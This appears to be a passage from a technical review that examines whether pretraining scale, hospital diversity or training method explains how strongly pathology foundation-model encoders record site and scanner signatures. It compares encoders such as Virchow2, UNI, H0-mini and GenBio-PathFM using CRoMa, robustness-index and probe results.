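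An unlabelled site signature is as hard to detect in a small encoder as in a large one. Scaling would make the problem worse only if training on more data weakened the signatures that researchers label but not the unlabelled ones. That could happen if developers chose training methods by their scores on benchmarks whose images are labelled by hospital, but no study here tests this.

### What would show that concealment grows with scale

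The main objection to this argument is that researchers found these failures because their tools improved. They could not report the worst tenth of tiles until they had a way to score single tiles. Older encoders usually look worse when tested with the new tools. Site matches or outweighs biology for 90.5% of Phikon's Camelyon tiles and 12.9% of Virchow2's. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) relate the differences between their 20 encoders to both pretraining scale and training objective. Yajnik and colleagues found that pathology encoders consistently withstood eleven realistic image changes better than older convolutional networks, though the gains from size diminished.

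The objection counts strongly against the claim that large encoders have more failures, but less against the claim that their failures are harder to find. The second claim depends on the difference between an easy measurement and a demanding one, so a fair test would have to track both as an encoder grows. Researchers could train the same network with the same recipe on, for example, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million slides from one archive, and run the full set of measurements on each version.

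Scaling would count as concealing site signatures if the k-NN probe's site accuracy fell towards chance while a linear probe's stayed near 100%, if the median CRoMa rose while the worst tenth fell, or if accuracy rose within institutions but not across them. Existing pairs of encoders provide only partial evidence of this. From Virchow to Virchow2, k-NN site accuracy fell on two of three datasets while linear accuracy held steady on another set of tiles, which is consistent with concealment. However, the worst tenth of CRoMa scores improved, and the two versions differ in more than their corpora.

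Another test would deliberately withhold a label. The PLISM slides, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* also used, show the same tissue under 13 staining conditions and seven scanners. A team could rank encoders by their robustness to scanner alone and check how well that ranking predicts their robustness to stain. If it predicted well for small encoders and poorly for large ones, good scores on labelled confounders would be weaker evidence of robustness to unlabelled ones as encoders grow. The same check would work for diagnostic errors. Grisi and colleagues found that median CRoMa tracks how much accuracy a diagnostic probe loses to an engineered shortcut. If scaling conceals shortcuts, that link would be weaker among the largest encoders.

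## Whether slide count, number of hospitals or model size explains the differences

Comparing successive versions of one encoder rarely separates the effects of more slides, more hospitals and a bigger network, because developers tend to change several of them at once. These properties vary more independently across encoders from different developers. For example, Prov-GigaPath has 1.1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 171,000 slides, while Hibou-B has 86 million parameters and was pretrained on over a million. If one property drives robustness, encoders with more of it should tend to score better across the field, even if there are a few exceptions.

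### Slide count

The table lists the 20 pathology encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested, from most slides to fewest, followed by their control, which was trained on photographs. Site accuracy and median CRoMa are both measured on Camelyon. Site accuracy is from a k-NN probe, and guessing would give 0.50.

| Encoder | Slides | Parameters | Source of the corpus | Site accuracy | Median CRoMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
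| Virchow2 | 3.1M | 632M | Memorial Sloan Kettering | 0.957 | 0.20 |
| Virchow | 1.5M | 632M | Memorial Sloan Kettering | 0.944 | 0.16 |
| H-optimus-1 | over 1M | 1.1B | Bioptimus (private) | 0.978 | 0.08 |
| Hibou-B | over 1M | 86M | HistAI (private) | 0.999 | −0.09 |
| Hibou-L | over 1M | 307M | HistAI (private) | 1.000 | −0.44 |
| H-optimus-0 | 500k | 1.1B | Bioptimus (private) | 0.965 | 0.05 |
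| UNI2-h | over 350k | 681M | Mass General Brigham | 0.986 | 0.04 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177k | 1.1B | HistAI, TCGA and two other collections | 0.927 | 0.19 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171k | 1.1B | Providence | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| UNI | 100k | 307M | Mass General Brigham | 0.999 | −0.03 |
| CONCH v1.5 | 100k | 307M | journal articles, teaching material | 0.913 | 0.19 |
| GPFM | 72k | 307M | 33 public collections | 0.999 | −0.10 |
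| Phikon-v2 | 58k | 307M | public collections, including TCGA | 0.999 | −0.21 |
| MUSK | 33k | 307M | TCGA, captioned images | 0.983 | 0.04 |
| CONCH | 21k | 86M | journal articles, teaching material | 0.954 | 0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 12k | 1.1B | TCGA | 0.977 | 0.11 |
| mSTAR | 12k | 307M | TCGA | 0.984 | 0.02 |
| H0-mini | 6k | 86M | TCGA | 0.926 | 0.17 |
| Phikon | 6k | 86M | TCGA | 1.000 | −0.20 |
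| Prost40M | 2k | 22M | two prostate collections | 0.999 | −0.32 |
| DINOv2-B | none | 86M | everyday photographs | 0.912 | 0.05 |

The five encoders trained on over a million slides average a score of −0.02, and the six trained on fewer than 22,000 average 0.00. Hibou-L, trained on over a million slides, comes last, while CONCH, trained on about 21,000, ties with Virchow2 for first.

A rank correlation makes use of the whole table. Rank the 20 pathology encoders from lowest to highest by slide count, then again by median CRoMa, and let ties share the average of their ranks. With d for the difference between an encoder's two ranks and n for the number of encoders, Spearman's coefficient is:

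ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Hibou-L has rank 17 by slides (tied with Hibou-B and H-optimus-1) and rank 1 by CRoMa, so the difference d is 16 and d² is 256. CONCH has ranks 6 and 19.5, so its d² is about 182. The d² values for the 20 models add up to 1,055, so ρ = 1 − 6,330 ÷ 7,980 = 0.21, or 0.20 with the standard correction for ties.

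With 20 encoders, a correlation coefficient has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The same correlation with slide count is 0.13 on TCGA 4×4 and −0.05 on Tolkach ESCA. Slide count is also nearly unrelated to how well the k-NN probe identifies the hospital on Camelyon (−0.12).

However, the coefficient is sensitive to which encoders are included. Hibou-L, Hibou-B, CONCH and H0-mini account for 70% of the sum of squares, and without the two Hibou models ρ rises to 0.40. Slide counts are also not directly comparable across encoders. H0-mini learned to copy the output of H-optimus-0 on 6,093 TCGA slides, so it benefited indirectly from the 500,000 slides used to train H-optimus-0. Crediting H0-mini with those 500,000 slides raises ρ from 0.20 to 0.30. The 100,000 slides attributed to CONCH v1.5 were used to train UNI, whose weights CONCH v1.5 started from before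 training on 1.26 million captioned images.

Slide count explains the differences much better within a narrower group. Apart from Hibou, the table has seven encoders that Grisi and colleagues list as trained with plain DINOv2. From fewest slides to most, they are Phikon-v2, UNI, Prov-GigaPath, UNI2-h, H-optimus-0, Virchow and Virchow2, and their median CRoMa on Camelyon rises at every step, from −0.21 to 0.20. H-optimus-1, whose training method is listed as undisclosed, also fits this order. Li and colleagues plotted a clean upward trend for six public encoders, all of which are among these eight.

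The trend in that plot holds for a selection of encoders that leaves out both Hibou models, although they also used DINOv2. Adding them back lowers the group's coefficient from 1 to 0.50, which could easily occur by chance with nine encoders. More slides probably help this kind of encoder, but a million did not guarantee a good result.

A lack of variety in the training slides does not obviously explain Hibou's results. According to the supplement to *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, the Hibou corpus holds 936,441 H&E slides and 202,464 slides with other stains, from 306,400 cases that include animal biopsies and loose-cell samples. Grisi and colleagues also list HistAI as a source for GenBio-PathFM, which has one of the highest scores in the table. The two developers may have used quite different slides from HistAI, but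 the shared source makes it hard to attribute Hibou's results to the supplier alone.

### An encoder that never trained on slides

DINOv2-B, the control trained on everyday photographs, has a median CRoMa of 0.05 on Camelyon and scores higher than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, including UNI2-h and Prov-GigaPath. Its median is 0.18 on Tolkach ESCA, where it scores higher than seven of the 20, and 0.01 on TCGA 4×4, where it scores higher than only Prost40M.

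On Camelyon, for a typical tile in DINOv2-B, a photograph encoder, the nearest tile with the same tissue from the other hospital is at rank 32, and the nearest with different tissue from the same hospital is at rank 50. In UNI2-h, a pathology encoder, those ranks are 379 and 570. Pathology training packs tiles into tight groups that share both tissue and hospital, and these groups are purer than those a photograph encoder produces. This helps with recognising tissue within one hospital, but it does not bring the same tissue from two hospitals together unless the training also closes the gap between their groups.

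*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* reports a similar result for single slides. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in the three MOSAIC tests where the match came from a different slide than the reference tile and the distractor came from the same slide.

| Encoder | Pretraining slides | HER2ST, breast | CCTGS, bowel | TIGER, breast |
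|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | none | 55 | 60 | 36 |
| Midnight-12k | 12k | 46 | 72 | 20 |
| CONCH v1.5 | 100k | 45 | 56 | 21 |
| UNI2-h | over 350k | 46 | 59 | 19 |
| H-optimus-0 | 500k | 44 | 55 | 22 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1M | 46 | 71 | 23 |

DINOv2 beat all five pathology encoders on both breast collections. On the bowel slides it beat three of them and clearly lost to Midnight-12k and Virchow2. Those two scored within three points of each other on every collection, although Virchow2 was trained on about 260 times as many slides.

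The control should not count as a robust encoder, because it recognises tissue less well than every pathology encoder, and a tile embedding that holds little information about tissue can also hold little about stain. But the control does rule out the simple explanation that each added slide weakens the site signature, since an encoder trained on no pathology slides would then have to be the least robust.

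### Model size

Parameter count predicts median CRoMa somewhat better than slide count does. The table gives the rank correlations for both, and for embedding length as a comparison, across the 20 pathology encoders.

| Property | Camelyon | TCGA 4×4 | Tolkach ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining slides | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Parameters | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Embedding length | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

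Only one of the three correlations for parameter count exceeds 0.45, the one on TCGA 4×4 (0.46). The two best encoders on that dataset, Midnight-12k and GenBio-PathFM, both have over a billion parameters and had TCGA slides in their pretraining corpora. Without these two encoders, the correlation falls to 0.28.

Embedding length is the best predictor of the three, though it is not among the usual explanations. It depends partly on network size and partly on which of the network's outputs the developers use. Virchow and Virchow2 produce embeddings of 2,560 numbers because their developers join the network's summary of the tile to the average over its patches, which doubles the length. Longer embeddings might have more room for tissue features, or their developers might also have had better data and newer training methods. The table does not show which explanation is right, and the same doubt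 applies to slide count and parameter count.

Yajnik and colleagues instead studied size by altering the images. They froze twelve pathology encoders, from Hibou-B to the billion-parameter H-optimus models, along with two older convolutional networks. They trained a linear probe on each of four tile collections to separate tumour from other tissue. They then altered the test tiles in eleven ways, including noise, compression, stain shifts, blur and rotation. For each kind of change and each limit on its strength, they searched for the version that most damaged the probe's predictions.

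An encoder's score for one kind of change is its AUROC averaged over limits from the weakest to the strongest setting. Scores were lowest for noise, brightness and compression, at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and higher for stain and colour, at 0.6 to 0.75. Blur, rotation, cropping and zoom did the least harm, with scores of 0.8 to 1.0.

The correlation between parameter count and average score was between 0.15 and 0.55. Scores plateaued at 300 to 600 million parameters. Prov-GigaPath and the two H-optimus models, all with more than a billion parameters, did no better and sometimes did worse.

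To test the encoders on unfamiliar tiles, the team also split each collection's tiles into five groups by their embeddings, trained the probe on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Here the correlation between parameter count and AUROC was 0.22 (p = 0.096). They describe a slight decline beyond 600 million parameters, but the interval around their estimate runs from −0.16 to 0, so a flat line fits about as well.

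These tests are decent evidence that size alone does not make an encoder robust to image changes, but weaker evidence about site signatures. Phikon-v2 was consistently among the most robust encoders in these tests, yet it has the third-lowest median CRoMa on Camelyon. A probe can still give the right answer after a tile's stain is shifted, even if the embedding records the shift. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the pretraining data matters more than parameter count, but they did not measure diversity, so its role is a guess.

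Studies with real scanners also suggest that larger size does not ensure robustness to scanner differences, although the accounts here are second-hand. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an experiment that digitised the same slides on different scanners. The diagnostic models' AUROC stayed largely stable, but their calibration (how well the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies) shifted with the scanner, and neither model size nor pretraining scale reliably predicted how much. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, reports that H0-mini outscored larger encoders on slides whose appearance varied across several scanners and stains.

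### How many hospitals fed each corpus

Nobody has published a clear list of how many hospitals contributed to each encoder's training data, and for several encoders the developer names only itself as a source. The supplement to *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* describes enough corpora for a rough comparison. The last three columns of the table give the median CRoMa on each dataset.

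| Encoder | Hospitals behind the corpus | Slides | Camelyon | TCGA 4×4 | Tolkach ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | one cancer centre in New York | 1.5M | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| UNI | two Boston hospitals, plus a public collection of normal tissue | 100k | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 28 cancer centres in one network | 171k | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Phikon | the many contributors to TCGA | 6k | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
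| Midnight-12k | the many contributors to TCGA | 12k | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Prov-GigaPath was trained on more slides than UNI, from 28 centres rather than two main hospitals, and has more than three times the parameters. If the number of hospitals had a large effect, all three differences should shift the scores in the same direction. The two models score nearly the same on Camelyon and TCGA 4×4, and UNI is slightly ahead on Tolkach ESCA.

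Virchow, from a single cancer centre, outscores both of them on every dataset. Phikon and Midnight-12k were both trained on TCGA alone, which has far more contributing sites than any of the private corpora with a known count, yet they rank at opposite ends of the field on Tolkach ESCA and TCGA 4×4. Phikon's slides are a subset of the kind Midnight-12k used, so the presence or absence of many hospitals does not explain the gap between the two.

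It is harder to tell which hospitals supplied the largest corpora. Sources disagree about whether Virchow2's training data included slides from institutions other than the one in New York. For H-optimus-1, Grisi and colleagues name the company but no hospitals. Atlas 2, which scores well on the RI, was trained on slides from three named institutions, two German and one American.

The number of institutions may also be a poor measure of how varied the slides are. Slides from 28 centres in one network could share scanners, suppliers and staining protocols, while one large referral hospital may hold slides that other laboratories prepared, scanned over many years on several machines. HERO's 575,000 slides, for example, came from one laboratory but were scanned on three platforms. HERO scored 0.607 on the Plism test of consistency across scanners and stains, while the best of the six encoders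 that Li and colleagues compared it with scored 0.480. They credit the variety of the archive, a sampling rule that stops common tissue patterns from crowding out rare ones, and a stronger training recipe. They did not train a version on a narrower archive, citing limited computing power.

Counting the contributing hospitals is even harder for CONCH because, after its 21,000 slides, it trained on more than 1.1 million image-caption pairs, mostly from published articles, whose images come from a great many laboratories.

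### What "diversity" counts

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* bases its conclusion that "data diversity outweighs data volume" on a comparison of 19 encoders on 31 diagnostic tasks, with 6,818 patients in all. For the vision-only encoders, the team correlated average AUROC with the numbers of slides, patients and "tissue sites" in the pretraining corpus.

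The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.74, and most were not statistically significant. The two exceptions were both for tasks about visible tissue structure: 0.73 with the number of patients and 0.74 with the number of tissue sites. The team did not adjust for testing several correlations, so one of these might not survive a stricter analysis. Volume and diversity are also less distinct than the slogan suggests, since the number of patients is itself a measure of volume.

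"Site" in this study means a place in the body. The Shannon entropy in the supplement is based on the share of slides from each organ or tissue. Entropy is highest when slides are spread evenly over many categories, and 2 raised to the entropy gives the number of equally common organs that would produce the same value.

| Corpus | Entropy, in bits | Equivalent number of equally common organs |
|---|---|---|
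| UNI | 4.03 | 16 |
| Virchow2 | 3.97 | 16 |
| Virchow | 3.31 | 10 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 2.21 | 5 |

Prov-GigaPath is the least diverse of the four by this index because lung tissue makes up 45% of its slides and bowel tissue 30%, even though the slides come from 28 hospitals. UNI, with two main hospitals, is the most diverse. An index of hospitals would probably reverse the order of these two, so the finding cannot be evidence that adding hospitals weakens site signatures. The team recommend "various sources of data" in their discussion, but their index did not measure the diversity of hospitals.

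The outcome also differs, because AUROC on external patients reflects many things besides site signatures, above all how well the encoder represents the relevant disease. Organ variety plausibly improves that representation. The team found a moderate correlation (0.41) between the number of slides of a tissue in an encoder's pretraining data and its performance on tasks in that tissue, relative to other encoders.

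### Experiments that change one thing

Comparing more existing encoders would not separate the effects of properties that tend to occur together, and several of the 20 encoders share developers or even weights. Isolating a cause requires training the same network twice and changing only one thing.

In *OpenMidnight*, Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether slide count explains the differences. They rebuilt the Midnight-12k recipe with open code and about 12,000 TCGA slides. Their final version ranks fourth of 14 encoders on a broad accuracy benchmark, just behind Virchow2. They also trained the same 1.1-billion-parameter network once on all the slides and once on a random quarter of them, with the other settings unchanged, and scored both versions on ten tile tests.

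The average score was 0.815 with all the slides and 0.807 with a quarter of them. Nearly all of the gap comes from one test, the breast cancer collection BreakHis, where the score fell from 0.950 to 0.879. Over the other nine tests, the averages were 0.800 and 0.799. Increasing the number of slides from about 3,000 to 12,000 therefore made almost no difference to accuracy.

This is only indirect evidence about site signatures, because the tests measure accuracy rather than site information. The experiment also reduced the number of slides but kept much of the variety of hospitals, since a random quarter of TCGA still includes slides from most of its larger contributors. The result is therefore what we would expect if variety matters more than volume. Li and colleagues cite a similar recent study, in which what an encoder learned depended on the variety of slides rather than the number of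 tiles from each.

Grandhi and colleagues also retrained the encoder after removing all the breast slides, about a tenth of the corpus. The average score fell from 0.845 to 0.824 on breast-related tests but only from 0.784 to 0.780 on the others, which fits the finding about organ variety. Most of the loss was again in BreakHis. Nobody seems to have removed a set of hospitals in the same way and checked whether the encoder becomes more sensitive to site.

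The third comparison varied network size, with learning rates chosen for each size. The 86-million-parameter network averaged 0.789, the 307-million one 0.778 and the 1.1-billion one 0.816. The dip in the middle may be noise. Each configuration was trained only once, so the variation between identical runs is unknown and a difference of 0.01 is hard to interpret.

All of these ablation runs also had a bug: the term that should push embeddings apart had the wrong sign and pulled them together. Correcting it barely changed average accuracy (0.7704 before, 0.7689 after), so the accuracy comparisons probably stand. But the term acts directly on the distances between embeddings, which the RI and CRoMa measure, so the runs should be retrained before they are used to study site signatures.

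Retraining would be cheap by the standards of the field. The corrected version took 320 GPU-hours, which the team estimated cost about $800. TCGA records which site contributed each slide, so it could be used to directly compare encoders trained on slides from few hospitals and from many, with the number of slides and the mix of cancers held fixed. Camelyon is not part of TCGA and would be a fair dataset for comparing the two encoders. The test would cover only thousands of slides, while the claims for scale concern millions, but it would separate the effect of the number of hospitals from that of the number of slides.

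An experiment that adds hospitals while holding the number of images fixed might be easier to run on chest X-rays or retinal photographs. The images are small and unstained, and the best-known public chest X-ray collections each come from one hospital or network, so a developer could add hospitals one collection at a time. There appears to be little published evidence of this kind. The section on robustness in *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* takes both of its examples from pathology. A result from X-rays would also apply only partly to tissue slides. A hospital's mark on an X-ray comes from the machine, the exposure and the image processing, while slides also carry the effects of fixation, cutting and staining, and an encoder might be more or less sensitive to those.

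## Whether the training method matters more than scale

If the training objective rewards an encoder for recording the site, a different objective should weaken the site signature without more slides or parameters. Some newer encoders allow a rough check because each matches an older one in size or slide count but was trained differently. The table compares three such pairs with three in which developers mainly added slides or parameters, using scores from the Camelyon tests by Grisi and colleagues.

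| Pair | What stays about the same | What changes | Median CRoMa | Tiles at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon → H0-mini | 6,093 TCGA slides, 86M parameters | H0-mini learned to copy a larger encoder | −0.20 → 0.17 | 90.5% → 18.0% |
| UNI → CONCH v1.5 | 307M parameters, starting weights | further training on captioned images | −0.03 → 0.19 | 65.1% → 17.4% |
| Prov-GigaPath → GenBio-PathFM | 171k and 177k slides, 1.1B parameters | curated public slides, an added objective | 0.01 → 0.19 | 47.0% → 9.2% |
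| UNI → UNI2-h | developer, training method | over three times the slides, twice the parameters | −0.03 → 0.04 | 65.1% → 37.0% |
| Virchow → Virchow2 | 632M parameters | twice the slides, mixed magnifications | 0.16 → 0.20 | 22.1% → 12.9% |
| H-optimus-0 → H-optimus-1 | 1.1B parameters | twice the slides | 0.05 → 0.08 | 31.5% → 21.9% |

Changing the training method raised the median by 0.18 to 0.37, while scaling up raised it by 0.03 to 0.07. This comparison overstates the benefit of the methods, because each pair uses a method's best result. GPFM and MUSK used related methods and have medians of only −0.10 and 0.04. Each pair also differs in more than the method, so the training objective may not account for the whole gain.

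### Copying a larger encoder

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output of a large trained network (the teacher), whose weights stay fixed. *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology* (Filiot et al., 2025) describes H0-mini, a student of H-optimus-0. H0-mini is the same size as Phikon and trained on the same TCGA slides, but Phikon had no such teacher.

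The large gap between them means that an encoder with a small network or a small corpus does not necessarily group Camelyon tiles by hospital. But H0-mini benefited indirectly from the 500,000 slides used to train its teacher.

H0-mini also has a higher median CRoMa than its teacher, 0.17 against 0.05. The gain is in the more typical tiles, since the worst tenth hardly differs (−0.16 against −0.15). Other measures show a smaller advantage for the student or none. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports an RI, averaged over three datasets, of 0.814 for the student and 0.811 for the teacher. The student is slightly worse at recognising tumour on Camelyon, with a k-NN accuracy of 0.969 against 0.982.

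A student could inherit its robustness from a robust teacher, or the copying itself could produce it. Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026), in *DistillPath*, provide some evidence on this, because they trained the same 22-million-parameter student with four different teachers. Each run used 6,000 TCGA slides and took about a day on one consumer graphics card. For a tile with student embedding s and teacher embedding t, the main part of the objective is:

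L = 1 − cos(g(s), t)

Here g is a small network that converts the student's 384 numbers to the length of the teacher's embedding. L is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Further terms compare the tile's patches in the same way and match the distances and angles between tiles in a batch. The program recolours each tile at random but gives the student and teacher the same recoloured version. If the teacher's output shifts with the stain, the student's target shifts too, so the objective does not train the student to ignore stain.

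The table gives Plismbench scores, which measure consistency across scanners and stains. One set of students started from an existing pathology encoder that scored 0.307, and the other started from a network that was trained on everyday photographs and scored 0.383.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student that started from pathology | Student that started from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0-mini | 0.540 | 0.495 | 0.543 |
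| H-optimus-0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.526 |
| Virchow2 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.490 |
| UNI2-h | 0.333 | 0.484 | 0.561 |

Every student improved, but the students' scores hardly follow the teachers'. UNI2-h is the least consistent teacher, yet it produced the most consistent student in the experiment. Students inheriting consistency from their teachers therefore can't fully explain the improvement. Neither can small size, because the same small network scored far lower before distillation. The random recolouring or the extra training on TCGA may have helped. Kaspar and colleagues did not run a version that continued training without a teacher, so their results don't separate these causes. They also ran each distillation only once.

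Alber and colleagues distilled Atlas 2 into two smaller encoders, Atlas 2-B with 86 million parameters and Atlas 2-S with 22 million. Their Camelyon RIs, multiplied by 100, are 87.3 and 84.5, compared with 94.0 for Atlas 2. Two other 22-million-parameter encoders in the same comparison score 4.3 and 26.5. Atlas 2-S also scores higher than Virchow2 (79.9), which is 29 times its size, though it is slightly behind on the TCGA tiles (80.3 against 82.2). Both distilled models score a little higher than Atlas 2 on Plismbench. They are less accurate on the prediction tests, averaging 65.5 for Atlas 2-B and 63.6 for Atlas 2-S, against 67.7 for Atlas 2.

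A small encoder can therefore resist site signatures. But the teacher here has two billion parameters and was trained on the largest corpus in the field, so development still relied on large scale at an earlier stage.

Copying other encoders doesn't always work. GPFM learned partly from UNI, Phikon and CONCH while training on its own 72,000 slides with DINOv2, yet its median CRoMa is negative. Two of its three teachers also have negative medians, and the DINOv2 objective still rewarded any feature that distinguishes tiles.

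### Learning from captions

Vision-language training pairs each image with a caption and pulls the two embeddings together. For a batch of pairs, let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and let τ be a small constant. A standard objective makes this quantity small for every image:

L_i = −log( exp(s_ii ÷ τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(s_ij ÷ τ) )

L_i is small when image i lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions. Suppose its caption describes nests of squamous cells with keratin. The tile's unusually purple color doesn't help identify that caption in the batch, because no caption mentions purple, but it is useful under a DINO-style objective because it distinguishes the tile from others.

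An encoder trained on captions that omit the stain can still retain site information. Stain can help link images to captions if it correlates with the subject, for example if one laboratory supplied most of the lymphoma images. Even when it doesn't help, training doesn't penalize the encoder for recording it, so site information from an earlier training stage can survive.

CONCH learned from unlabelled slides before it learned from captions. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurately linear probes identified the hospital from CONCH's final embeddings. On CAMELYON16, accuracy was 0.999, the same as for vision-only encoders. On lung cancer slides from three TCGA sites, where guessing gives 0.33, it was 0.72 for CONCH and 0.96 to 0.997 for six vision-only pathology encoders. So CONCH carries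 less site information on the lung slides, but still a great deal. DINOv2 trained on photographs scored 0.73 there, so a score this low doesn't require captions, but CONCH is unusual in also recognising tissue well.

The best evidence for training with captions is the comparison of UNI with CONCH v1.5, because CONCH v1.5 started from UNI's weights and kept the same network size. On Camelyon, the RI rose from 0.108 to 0.774, and the k-NN probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 0.999 to 0.913. Scaling up to UNI2-h improved both measures less than captions did, giving an RI of 0.515 and a hospital-identification accuracy of 0.986.

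The 1.26 million captioned images probably came from many laboratories, so they could have weakened the site signature even without their text. Training one copy of UNI on the images alone and another on the images with captions would settle this. Results for other text-trained encoders are also uneven. MUSK, trained on captions, has a Camelyon RI of 0.366. On the MOSAIC lung slides, CONCH v1.5 matched tiles across institutions less accurately than Virchow2 or either encoder trained on photographs.

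### Replacing the image with a description

Zhang and colleagues take the idea further with GLMP, which derives its embeddings from text. Virchow2 first sorts a slide's tiles into groups of similar tissue. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, then receives about 250 representative tiles and writes a description of each group. Its instructions are to describe cells and tissue architecture and to leave out colour and brightness. A text encoder converts each description into a vector, and each tile's embedding is an average of these vectors, weighted by how closely the tile resembles each group.

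| Dataset | Slides | Guessing | GLMP | Vision-only pathology encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16, lymph node | 56 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| TCGA, lung | 30 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.956 to 0.997 |
| AI4SkIN, skin | 60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.989 to 0.998 |
| TumSeg, skin | 38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.890 to 0.928 |

The table shows how accurately a linear probe identified the site. GLMP comes closer to removing site information than any other encoder in this comparison, though the probe still performs above chance on all four datasets. The team also tested a prompt that asked for stain intensity and colour as well as biology, and the probe then identified the site on CAMELYON16 much more accurately. This is the cleanest experiment on the caption argument, because the images and networks stayed the same and only the content of the text changed.

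The probe may understate how much of the site signature remains, however. All the embeddings from one slide are mixtures of the same few descriptions, so a probe trained on 56 slides has far fewer distinct examples than tiles. The method also loses tissue detail. On the TCGA lung slides, some of the ordinary encoders recognised tumour more accurately than GLMP when the training data included slides from the test hospital. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash cut tumour accuracy on CAMELYON16 from 0.91 to 0.74. GLMP is not evidence that scale is unnecessary, because it depends on a 632-million-parameter encoder and a frontier language model.

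### Adding a predictive objective

GenBio-PathFM is an image-only encoder that performs about as well as CONCH and Virchow2 on these tests. Its two-stage training method, JEDI, combines the DINO family of methods with JEPA, in which a network predicts the embedding of a hidden part of an image from the visible part. Kapse and colleagues (2026), in *GenBio-PathFM*, argue that simply adding slides is inefficient because common tissue patterns dominate what the network learns, so they also built a procedure that automatically selects a varied set of tissue tiles.

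Among the 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested on Camelyon, GenBio-PathFM has the highest RI (0.842), the smallest share of tiles at or below zero, and the least negative worst tenth (−0.07). It is also the only one that no other encoder beat on both the median and the worst tenth in any of the three datasets. Prov-GigaPath, which has almost the same number of parameters and was trained on almost the same number of slides, has an RI of 0.375.

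The two encoders are nearly equal in scale, so something else explains the gap, though not necessarily the JEPA stage. Grisi and colleagues caution against crediting JEPA alone, because the encoders they compared also differ in size, curation, corpus composition and overlap with the test data. Overlap is less of a concern on Camelyon than on the TCGA tiles, because Camelyon is not among GenBio-PathFM's disclosed sources.

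There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that JEPA is the cause, because like DINOv2's masked patches, it can reward a network for recording the stain and scanner, which the visible and hidden parts of a tile share. Curation seems at least as plausible an explanation, since Li and colleagues attribute part of HERO's consistency to a similar sampling rule. No published study compares site signatures in GenBio-PathFM trained with and without the JEPA stage.

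### Retraining finished encoders

Two studies from 2026 took pretrained encoders and trained them further to give similar outputs for the same tissue under different scanners and stains. This changes the objective while keeping each encoder's original corpus and network fixed, which no comparison between separately trained encoders can do.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, from July, covers ten encoders. All its authors work at Waiv, which develops pathology encoders, including one of the ten. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, from November, describes a method called SPECTRA and covers seven encoders. The table shows the average RI across Camelyon, TCGA 2×2 and Tolkach ESCA, before and after retraining, for the encoders in the Waiv study whose corpus size is public.

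| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Parameters | Waiv | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 12k | 1.1B | 0.759 → 0.924 | 0.759 → 0.908 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1M | 632M | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.861 → 0.909 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177k | 1.1B | 0.886 → 0.918 | not tested |
| H-optimus-0 | 500k | 1.1B | 0.811 → 0.917 | 0.800 → 0.906 |
| UNI2-h | over 350k | 681M | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.757 → 0.907 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171k | 1.1B | 0.622 → 0.885 | not tested |
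| H0-mini | 6k | 86M | 0.814 → 0.868 | not tested |
| Phikon-v2 | 58k | 307M | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.470 → 0.836 |
| Phikon | 6k | 86M | 0.476 → 0.630 | not tested |

Waiv's average rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and accuracy did not fall overall. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6, with gains for all ten encoders. The exceptions were H0-mini, which ranked slightly lower on one set of tile tests, and GenBio-PathFM, whose gene prediction score fell by 0.002. None of the five hospitals in the Camelyon data had contributed slides to the retraining, so the improvement carried over to new sites.

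The SPECTRA paper notes, though, that as of September 2026 the Waiv study had not specified its training objective, its training data or which weights changed. Outsiders can test the two encoders that Waiv released, but they can't establish why the retraining worked.

SPECTRA's training method is fully described, and its objective nearly reverses the incentive in ordinary pretraining. It trains on matching tiles from the PLISM slides, using 50 of their 91 combinations of stain and scanner. Each training step picks two combinations and 900 tissue locations. The encoder embeds a tile from one combination and must find the tile from the same location among the other combination's 900 tiles. The objective has the same form as the caption objective above, with the other scan's tiles in place of the captions.

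All 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, so recognising either does not help the encoder pick the right tile. It can succeed only by recognising the tissue, and it does better if its output stays the same when the scanner and stain change.

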